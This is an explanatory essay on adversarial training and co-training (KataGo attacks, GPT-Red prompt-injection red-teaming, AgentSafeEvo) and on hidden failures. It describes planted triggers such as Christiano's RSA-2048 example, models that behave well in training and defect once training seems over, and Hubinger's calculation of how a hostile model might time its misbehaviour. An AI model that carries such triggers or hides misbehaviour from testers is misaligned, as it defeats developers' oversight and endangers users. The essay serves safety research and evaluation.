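| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level even with 512 visits. The May 2023 version lost nearly half of its games at 4,096 visits, and each of the other defended programs lost most of its games to at least one attacker. Almost all the attackers used a new variety of ring. The exception, which achieved the 91% result against the December 2023 version, exploited an unrelated mistake involving the rule against repeated positions.

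The attacker's compute was 467% of the vision transformer's mostly because that program had trained so briefly, not because the defence succeeded. The attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days spent on the original KataGo attacker. Adapting it to the vision transformer took about 410 more, or 73% of the program's own compute. Without any adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against this kind of network, which it had never seen.

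The defences did make attacks harder. The attackers that won 81% and 91% of games against the iteratively trained program at 512 visits did poorly when the program searched further, and the one that had won 81% won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But the defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against it with equal search.

### What failed in iterated training

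Co-training can fail by cycling through the same strategies. A rock-paper-scissors player who trains only against the latest opponent will switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The Go program did not fail this way. Its training data included games from every round, so the final version could still beat all the earlier attackers when it searched at least a little. It lost because there were more varieties of ring than nine rounds had uncovered. These varieties look much the same to an amateur and are equally easy to stop, but the network had evidently not learned a general rule for dealing with them.

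Some rounds also made the defence look more successful than it was. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly badly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat all of those programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Finding attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might succeed if developers could produce the attacks with less compute.

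To compare defences, they define training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than its target. An experiment can only give an upper limit, because a better attack method might need less. For a 50% win rate, the limit can't exceed the target's own training compute, since a copy of the target wins half the time. The attacker that won 81% of games lowers this limit to about 5% of the target's training compute at 512 visits.

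The attack took much less compute than the defence, though the percentage depends on what counts as the defence. The final program took about 28,300 GPU-days in total, of which 21,700 went to the original KataGo and about 6,600 to iterated training, including its attackers. The successful attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the total but 21% of the compute added by iterated training.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But those games came from the original attacker. KataGo's first defence had reduced that attacker's success even more, and further training of the attacker restored much of it. The hybrid network may be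 more robust, but measuring by how much would require training an attacker against it.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published attempt at co-training for language models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It was trained with about as much reinforcement learning compute as a recent production model.

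In a typical episode, a defender model works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. GPT-Red is allowed to change one thing that the defender reads, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the final attack stays within the rules and achieves a set goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The defenders train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks.

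Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker in smaller experiments: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. The learning attacker produced the most robust defenders, and their robustness rose fastest. Later versions of this attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, which suggests the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

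When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. In another run, with nine frozen defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others. For this reason, the final version of GPT-Red trained against many defenders. A developer who co-trains only one attacker and one defender may get a model that is robust to only a few strategies.

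GPT-Red also does well outside its training tasks. OpenAI reports that in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human participants. Some of the advantage comes from testing draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 without attack training roughly matched the human attacks when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

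### How independent are the tests of GPT-5.6?

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What its training had left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | Those attacks (it trained on the weaker half) | More than 50% robust, and up to 89%, across these three kinds of test |
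| One dataset from each area, such as web search | Those datasets | |
| Coding tasks with access to files and tools | The whole area | |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | The scenarios | Less than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that people had written for the competition | The attacks | No attack succeeded |

The test behind the less-than-4% result is better than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. The test also left out the additional filters that protect deployed systems, so real attackers might succeed less often. But GPT-Red had supplied the attacks used in training, so GPT-5.6 had already learned from many examples of how GPT-Red tends to attack. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries is missing from both the training and the test.

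GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. In the test, it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its parameters had not been trained against that model. The equivalent in the Go experiments would be testing the final program against attackers from before the last round. The program beat those attackers easily but lost to attackers trained against it. GPT-5.6 may well hold up better than the Go program, since it learned from a more varied attacker, but these tests can't determine whether it does.

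The first three rows are also less reassuring than the last two. Robustness of just over 50% means that nearly half the attacks in that set succeeded. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and grading errors kept some scores below 100% for every model. Still, resistance to one collection of attacks carried over only partly to harder attacks or new kinds of task.

The human-written attacks are the only ones in the table that did not come from automated red-teaming. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading mistake. But people wrote these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to it. Nasr and colleagues showed that earlier defences could score almost perfectly against fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

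GPT-5.6 also became much more robust to direct prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Robustness to one difficult class of attack that GPT-Red discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent confirmation.

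One outside comparison is Anthropic's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the attack success rate rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with 15. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so isn't a neutral judge, but its test used a different attacker.

### Co-training between equals

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of the attacker and defender against one another, which made it easier to see what each side gains. Both sides started from the open model Qwen3-8B. The attacker first learned from about 10,000 examples how to construct tasks with something harmful in the user's request, a tool's description or its output. Then the two trained together. The defender earned one reward for staying safe and another for doing the legitimate part of the task, so refusing everything would forfeit the second. The attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's average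 reward.

The cross-play test used 100 starting scenarios that neither side had trained on:

| Attacker | Defender | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | Before co-training | 55.81% |
| After co-training | Before co-training | 92.59% |
| After co-training | After co-training | 49.82% |

The final attacker's success rate was nearly 43 percentage points lower against the final defender than against the original one. The success rate of the current attacker against the current defender fell by just six points during training, because both sides had improved a lot. A steady success rate during co-training is therefore a poor measure of how robust a model has become.

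The final defender still failed in 49.82% of cases against an attacker of its own size that it had trained with. No attacker in this test had trained against the finished defender, so this rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The researchers also measured how much it helps to let the attacker learn, using two benchmarks:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench |
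|---|---|---|
| None | 49.11% | 60.43% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 31.01% | 38.64% |
| Against a learning attacker | 22.91% | 32.89% |
| The same, with more weight on informative tasks | 17.84% | 31.25% |

The fixed attacker also generated new tasks throughout training, so the difference between the second and third rows comes from the other attacker's learning, not just from fresh examples. Learning helped, but training against the fixed attacker accounted for most of the reduction. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, training against the fixed attacker lowered attack success from 22.20% to 6.71%, and the full co-training method lowered it to 6.18%.

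In Self-RedTeam, an earlier method that *AgentSafeEvo* mentions, a single model learns to play both attacker and defender. This resembles the self-play used to train the Go program KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program trained only against itself has little incentive to explore unfamiliar situations. A language model that attacks itself could have the same problem, although their evidence comes only from Go.

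### Why co-training moves the limit

Co-training would remove the limit on what adversarial training can guarantee if the final attacker were a best response to the final model. But for the large systems developers care about, nobody can compute a best response or confirm that an attacker is one. Theorems about self-play don't solve this problem, because they describe idealised procedures that real training only approximates.

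The earlier guarantee still applies with a stronger training search. Another attacker finds at most $e + d$, where $e$ is what the training search finds and $d$ is the other attacker's advantage. In the Go experiments, each improved program quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, so $e$ was below 5%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the final program, which had been through nine rounds of co-training. They started from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings. After about 500 GPU-days of training, less than 2% of the program's total compute, the new attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits, so $d$ was more than 55 percentage points.

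Co-training improves on a fixed search because it keeps producing useful examples as the model improves and covers every attack that the learning attacker discovers along the way. It can also raise the compute that the next attacker needs. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute per percentage point of win rate against the adversarially trained KataGo than against the original. They think much more of this training might eventually raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical. Whether it would depends on the offence-defence slope, which nobody has yet measured for Go.

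Tseng and colleagues suggest other training methods that might do better, either by training against a whole population of strategies or by aiming directly at an equilibrium, as one program has done fairly successfully in the board game Stratego. They also suggest defences that keep learning after release. With ordinary co-training, the model's parameters stay fixed after release while attackers go on learning. A developer who wants to know how much training has extended the model's robustness should therefore freeze the finished model, train new attackers against it from several different starting points, and report how much compute the attackers needed to succeed.

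## Failures that no available search can trigger

Every new attacker trained against a finished model extends the search, but some failures may always remain. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A developer who searches for a year finds 24 failures, since $2^{24}$ seconds is about 194 days and $2^{25}$ is about 388. Doubling the search time adds one more. Someone who searches 1,000 times as long finds about ten more failures than the developer, however long the developer searched.

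The numbers are invented, but Christiano had reason to expect something like them because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a model will face situations that never came up in training. Someone patient enough could find every failure in this illustration, but Christiano also described a failure that no search available today can trigger.

### A model that waits for two numbers

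RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits, published as a challenge to mathematicians. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has made public. Christiano imagined a model that treats every input like this:

1. Check whether the input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048.
2. If it does, behave badly.
3. Otherwise, behave well.

Finding a number's factors is much harder than checking them. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but someone who tries the primes in order reaches 89 only on the 24th attempt. For RSA-2048, the check still takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no known method could find the factors on existing computers in a reasonable time.

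Suppose the adversary can read all of the model's parameters and understands perfectly what they do. It then knows exactly which inputs cause the failure, but it can't write one down, because every such input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and the model contains only their product. (If the model compared its input with a stored password, the adversary could copy the password.) A cleverer search doesn't help, because any method that finds a failing input has also factored RSA-2048.

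If bad behaviour has a loss of 1 and good behaviour a loss of 0, the worst-case loss is 1 but the found loss is 0, so adversarial training has nothing to correct. Computational hardness protected the model from attackers in the signature construction, but here it stops the developer from triggering the failure. Outside attackers can't trigger it for now either. But if someone factors the number after the model's release, every copy that reads the factors will misbehave.

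### Conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy

Evan Hubinger, who developed these ideas at OpenAI in 2019, pointed out that factoring is one of many examples. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy can serve as a trigger, because the model only has to recognise it, while the adversary has to produce an input that meets it. Problems in NP often have this property. The online notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a trigger that is a satisfying assignment to a given 3SAT formula. The small formula-computing network described earlier would work as such a trigger if the formula were large and hard enough.

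In another of Hubinger's examples, a model trained on web text could behave well until its input indicates that the year is 2030. A tester can type "2030" too, so the failure stays hidden only if the model requires evidence that is hard to invent, such as a large and consistent body of news from that year.

Hubinger also suggested using a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a trigger. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. For RSA-2048, the adversary can at least prove that a failing input exists, because mathematicians can show that a number is not prime without factoring it. In 2019, nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so even a developer who fully understood a model with this trigger could not have shown that it had a failing input.

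### What counts as unfindable depends on the date

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found it while working with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines, and several independent programs had checked it.

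If a developer had released a model with this trigger in October 2026, no adversary could have produced the input beforehand. A month later, anyone could download the proof. The model's parameters and the threat model would have stayed the same, but the failure would have gone from impossible to easy to trigger.

In practice, the proof would be too long for the model to read at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 400 words per page, that is more than 100 million words, so a model that reads a million words at a time could take in less than 1% of it. The model would have to run a proof checker or rely on shorter evidence, such as a news report about the proof, but a tester could have made up a news report in 2019. A good trigger must be easy for the model to check and hard for anyone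 to fake. The factors of RSA-2048 meet both requirements, since each has only about 300 digits and a single multiplication confirms them.

As of early December 2026, there is no public factorisation of RSA-2048. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* gives the public record as 896 bits and estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work by the best classical method. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) set that record with two 135-digit primes found with Claude and published on 19 September. A trigger that required those primes would have been out of reach until that day.

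Other recent news does not change the status of RSA-2048. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two improved attacks on shorter keys but reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. Germany's cybersecurity agency is reviewing a claim that someone has cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reports finding no public evidence for it. Experts also see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

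None of this rules out the possibility that someone has secretly found the factors and could already trigger Christiano's model. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December in some deployed cryptography are a reason for caution. A developer can therefore say only that a failure is out of reach of the methods known at a given date.

### Describing the situation instead of producing the input

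Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of producing an input that makes the model fail. For example, the adversary can specify "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without anyone having to factor the number. An overseer then examines the model and judges how it would behave in that situation.

Christiano proposed the method, and Hubinger wrote out a version in which the adversary and overseer are both an amplified form of the model, for instance many copies working together with extra time. It has three steps:

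1. The amplified model describes a situation in which the original model seems likely to behave unacceptably.
2. The amplified model judges whether the original would in fact do so.
3. If the answer is yes, training penalises the original model.

"Unacceptable" covers only seriously harmful behaviour, so honest mistakes and useless answers don't count. Hubinger then replaced the yes-or-no judgement with probabilities. Write $\alpha$ for the situation and $C$ for unacceptable behaviour, and consider an input drawn from the model's actual use. The penalty is

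$$P(\alpha) \times P(C \mid \alpha),$$

which is the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of unacceptable behaviour within it.

For example, suppose the overseer estimates a 10% chance that someone will publish the factors of RSA-2048 while the model is in use, and expects one input in 100 million to contain them if that happens. The probability that a given input contains them is then $0.1 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-9}$. From the model's parameters, the overseer concludes that the model would certainly misbehave on such an input, so the probability of misbehavior given that input is 1 and the penalty is $10^{-9}$. In ordinary adversarial training, the penalty would be zero.

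When a single event can set off many failures, the penalty depends heavily on whether the overseer assesses a single input or the whole period of use. If the model handles 10 billion inputs, a penalty of one in a billion per input means ten expected failures. These would come all at once, with a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about 100. If the overseer assessed the whole period instead, the penalty would be about 0.1.

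The product is the probability that the situation arises and the model behaves unacceptably in it. It can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, just as found loss can't exceed worst-case loss. Suppose the model has one other failure, which occurs in one of every million questions about drug doses:

| Description | Probability of the situation | Probability of bad behaviour in it | Product |
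|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | $0.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| The input asks about drug doses | 0.02 | $10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Any input at all | 1 | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The last description gives the exact total because it leaves nothing out. But it requires the overseer to know how often the model fails overall, which is the original problem. A narrow description is easier for the overseer to judge, but it misses every failure it doesn't cover.

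### Objections to relaxed adversarial training

An adversary that only has to describe situations may describe impossible ones. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" might not correspond to any real input, in which case the model shouldn't have to handle it. Christiano's version needed rules about which descriptions to allow. Hubinger's penalty needs fewer, because an impossible situation has zero probability and adds nothing to the penalty.

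The same feature helps when nobody can prove that a trigger exists. An overseer in 2019 could have penalised the Riemann trigger just by assigning some probability to a proof being found. But the penalty is only as accurate as the overseer's probability estimates. If the overseer in the example had put the chance of a published factorisation at 0.1% instead of 10%, the penalty would have been 100 times smaller.

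The adversary also has to think of the right description. This is easy if the model contains a readable check for the factors of RSA-2048, but a neural network can implement the same check in many forms, and it is hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same function. Descriptions may therefore be harder to produce than to check, just as inputs are. *low vs high stakes alignment* acknowledges that the defender may be unable to win even with relaxed adversarial training.

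For this reason, Hubinger argued that the method depends on progress in transparency, meaning tools for understanding what happens inside a model. Christiano hoped that amplification would keep the overseer ahead of the model it examines. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, describes a related plan:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model.
2. Use this structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its internal workings.
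3. Combine that program with a description of likely inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

If this worked, developers wouldn't need any examples of the model failing catastrophically. It is a hope for future research, and no one has yet done it for a powerful model.

Training against an overseer's estimate also has the same problem as training against a weak inner search. Training can lower the estimate by removing the trigger or by changing the model so that the overseer no longer recognises the trigger. After many rounds, only the failures that the overseer doesn't understand may remain. Christiano therefore thought that developers who weren't confident in their transparency tools should treat a potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rethink the project, because simply training it away might remove their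 only warning.

Hubinger accepted that this was a main concern but thought it could be solved, because the overseer only has to work until a model starts to deceive it. Before then, the risk is ordinary overfitting, with no model actively working against the overseer. This reply depends on the penalty preventing deception from arising, since it doesn't require the overseer to work on a model that already hides its behaviour behind an unreadable check.

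### Attacking the model from inside

Latent adversarial training is a practical relative of this method. The search changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves the input alone. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part $f$ and a second part $g$ and solve

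$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The only difference from the usual formula is that the change $\delta_i$ comes after the first part of the model.

Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and it sets one activation to 1 when it detects them and 0 otherwise. No feasible search can find an input that sets this activation to 1, but a latent attacker can change the activation directly. The bad behaviour then appears in training, where the model can learn not to produce it. This works only if the search covers the right layer and is allowed to make a large enough change.

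The method also relaxes the problem too much. Some internal states don't correspond to any possible input, so training may make a model robust to situations that can't occur. An attack on activations could also misuse a harmless ability, such as a part of the model that predicts what a hostile opponent will do.

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training could remove planted triggers without using them. They trained models on data that contained the triggers, then trained them further on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training meant changing the numerical representations of words.

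The table compares latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training. The percentages measure how much more the latent method improved the trade-off between robustness and performance on normal data.

| Experiment | Unfamiliar attacks or harmful text | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 68% | 68% for added patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classifier | 1.1% | 1.0% |
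| Llama 2 with Anthropic's dialogue data | No clear difference | Latent training better |
| Llama 2 with the BeaverTails data | Latent training better | Ordinary training better |

The gains were large for image patches and small for most other triggers. The two Llama 2 experiments used the same eight triggers, keywords that made the model output a nonsense string, but a different method worked better in each. Whether latent training removes a trigger evidently depends on details unrelated to the trigger.

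In some runs, the further training strengthened a trigger, making the model more likely to produce the planted response. This happened with all three methods, including random changes, so it doesn't require an adversary. Casper and colleagues point to an earlier case in which adversarial training had strengthened a language model's trigger. They could detect the effect because they knew the triggers, but a developer who didn't know them could not tell whether training had weakened or strengthened the hidden behaviour.

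These triggers were also much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Someone who tried enough keywords would have found the ones in Llama 2. The experiments therefore support the idea that attacks on activations can remove failures that no input triggered during adversarial training, but they don't test it on a trigger that was impossible to find. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the results were sensitive to the choice of layer.

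### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If no one can find a trigger in advance, a developer might still recognise it when it arrives. *low vs high stakes alignment* suggests using a fast detector for anomalous behaviour, which may raise a few false alarms. This is easier than deciding whether a model has any trigger, which Wurm proved to be hard, because the detector only has to check the current input.

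Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu analysed planted triggers in 2024 as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. A random draw selects one input as the trigger.
2. The attacker takes a normal function and changes its output on the trigger, while leaving it unchanged on almost all other inputs.
3. The defender receives the altered function and a single input, and has to say whether this input is the trigger or an ordinary one.

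The defender can win efficiently if the normal function belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains a fresh copy on the labeled inputs. If the copy and the suspect function disagree on the input being checked, that input is probably the trigger.

Suppose the attacker changed the output on one input in a million, and the defender labels 10,000 random inputs. The sample has only about a 1% chance of containing any altered output. If the copy is otherwise right on 99% of inputs, the defender catches the trigger about 98% of the time and raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

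Efficient learning is sufficient for detecting triggers but not necessary, because detection is easier than learning for some kinds of function, such as small decision trees. Under cryptographic assumptions, though, an attacker can construct triggers that no efficient defender can detect.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick an input on which newly trained copies tend to be wrong anyway. For a large language model, training a copy would also take about as much compute as training the original, and two copies would often give different answers for harmless reasons.

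### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

In the experiments, researchers planted the triggers deliberately, and the RSA-2048 example is a thought experiment. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a check for such a trigger. The check would find no trigger in any training input, so it would never affect the loss, and training would not push the parameters towards creating or keeping it. The check is also very unlikely to appear by chance.

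Hubinger worried about a different route to such failures, in which the model itself chooses the trigger. Suppose a model has goals that differ from its developers' and understands that it is in training. It might behave well so that training doesn't change those goals, and then look for evidence that training has ended. The most useful evidence would be something developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048. A model rewarded only for general planning could later come up with a check for those factors. The argument depends on assumptions about the model's goals and its understanding of its own situation.

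Christiano replies that a failure of this kind must use abilities that training has exercised. He distinguishes malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, from benign ones, in which it simply performs badly. Training makes a part of a model intelligent only by using and adjusting it. A part that never does anything in training therefore can't be intelligent, so a malign failure has to rely on parts that were active in training under different conditions.

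He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only test behaviour, they may conclude that humans always solve the problems, but if they could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that some do so only because they expect to die otherwise. The reasoning behind a future refusal would already be there, even though no test had triggered one.

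If this is right, developers can study what a model computes on its ordinary training inputs and look for reasoning that would lead to harm under other conditions, without having to find the trigger. Another researcher objected that this seemed to assume that models don't generalise beyond their training data. Christiano answered that he was claiming only that whatever makes a model intelligent must have done something during training. A model may still apply that intelligence in unfamiliar situations.

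More seriously, the relevant reasoning could be a very small part of what the model does. Some critics describe a model that devotes 99% of its thinking to acting exactly as a well-behaved model would, and 1% to deciding whether to stop. There may be so many ways to hide this 1% that only a complete understanding of the model would reveal it. The model could also use the same planning for legitimate tasks, so finding it would prove little.

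Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a sophisticated malign failure could lie in a part of the model that was completely inactive during training. It is a weaker reason to expect developers to find such a failure. A model that considers whether its training is over would do some of that thinking during training, but developers would need tools that could recognise it among everything else the model computes.

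## What can support a claim of worst-case reliability

Developers who can't rule out hidden failures still have to decide whether to release a model and what to tell its users about the risk. When they call a model "robust", they may mean any of three things:

| Claim | Content | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search claim | A stated search with a stated budget found no failure | A full description of the search and its results |
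| Rate claim | On inputs from a stated distribution, the model fails no more often than a stated rate | Random tests, or an estimate from a method with a known accuracy |
| Universal claim | The model fails on no input that the threat model allows | A proof |

A claim of worst-case reliability must cover every input. A model can meet a strict limit on its failure rate and still fail within minutes once someone searches for failures.

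### Looking for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train away one kind of failure almost completely. They had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. The system discarded any continuation that a classifier with 304 million parameters scored as too likely to introduce a physical injury. A failure was a continuation that introduced an injury and that the classifier let through.

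After training the classifier on ordinary stories, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote story snippets by hand that they considered injurious but the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

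The team then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding a failure. The snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, so most of these failures were probably there from the start.

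These short search times also show why a claim based on a search has to include the search budget. If search times follow an exponential distribution, a contractor who used the tool for one hour would have about a 10% chance of finding no failures in the final classifier. A developer could then truthfully report that an hour of searching found no failures, but this would be very weak evidence of reliability.

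The same system looked excellent on ordinary inputs. The team collected 100,033 new snippets without trying to fool the classifier, and 2,447 of them were injurious. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the injurious snippets, about one in 1,000. The team had set a strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Someone would have to read tens of thousands of random snippets to find an injurious one that the classifier missed.

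The version without adversarial training did as well on this test as the final one. There were too few misses to detect even a halving of the failure rate, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2.

The team later said its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it had fallen well short. One member used the tool to write a blatantly violent example in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make the doubling an overestimate of the real gain.

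It suggested that better execution might have worked, because most of the contractors' examples were borderline, the classifier was small, and the team had updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far adversarial training can go, but good evidence that a low failure rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how long an attacker will need to find a failure.

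### What clean tests say about later use

Evan Hubinger derived the chance that a model fails at least once on its next $m$ inputs after passing all $n$ random tests. The derivation assumes that every input has the same independent chance of failure, $f$.

Before any tests, treat every value of $f$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of $n$ clean tests is $(1-f)^n$, so after those tests the probability density of $f$ is $(n+1)(1-f)^n$, where the factor $n+1$ makes the total equal 1. The chance that the next $m$ inputs also go well is

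$$\int_0^1 (1-f)^m \,(n+1)(1-f)^n \, df = \frac{n+1}{m+n+1}.$$

The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs, 50% over the next million and 99.9% over the next billion. Testing can therefore support a strong claim only about a number of future inputs much smaller than the number of tests.

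The assumption that all failure rates are equally likely is too pessimistic for most models, since it implies a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time. A prior with more weight near zero lowers that chance, for example to 19% for a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$. But clean tests can't show which prior is right, because they look the same whether the true rate is one in a billion or zero.

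Hubinger also considered systems that can survive a single failure. If only a second failure would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is roughly the square of the chance of a single failure, so 1% becomes about 0.01%. This calculation relies even more than the original on failures being independent. If one event, such as the publication of a factorisation of RSA-2048, can trigger many failures, the second may happen at the same time as the first.

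An attacker violates the independence assumption by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random. If a tester sees no failure in 10,000 random tests of the model with twenty switches, the formula gives a 3.8% chance of a failure in the next 400 inputs. But the climbing search is guaranteed to find one within 400 trial flips. The failure rate on random inputs is low, but the formula gives the wrong answer here because the search's inputs don't come from the distribution the tester sampled.

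The model can have the same effect if it behaves differently once it recognises that testing is over. Its options are much more limited if it can't tell the difference. Hubinger worked out the best strategy for such a model if it wants to behave well on all $n$ test inputs and then misbehave on at least one of $m$ inputs after release. It should behave well on each input with the probability $p$ that maximises $p^n(1-p^m)$, which makes its chance of misbehaving after release $m/(m+n)$, almost the same as before. The bound on the failure rate can therefore hold even for a hostile model, if the model can't tell tests from real use.

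### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure that random tests would almost never find. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure common, then weights each result to correct for the change in distribution.

A simpler example is a model with 20 switches that fails only when all of them are on. Under uniform sampling, the failure probability is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If the tester instead turns each switch on with probability 0.9, all 20 are on in about 12% of samples. Each of these failures is weighted by $(0.5/0.9)^{20} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and after a few hundred samples the average is close to the correct $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the tester mistakenly makes switches more likely to be off, the failure will almost certainly not turn up and the estimate will be zero.

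Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of Spanish words. To learn the true probabilities, they first ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to only 65,536 runs of the model.

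An alternative to importance sampling estimates the probability of failure without searching for a failing input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat plain sampling.

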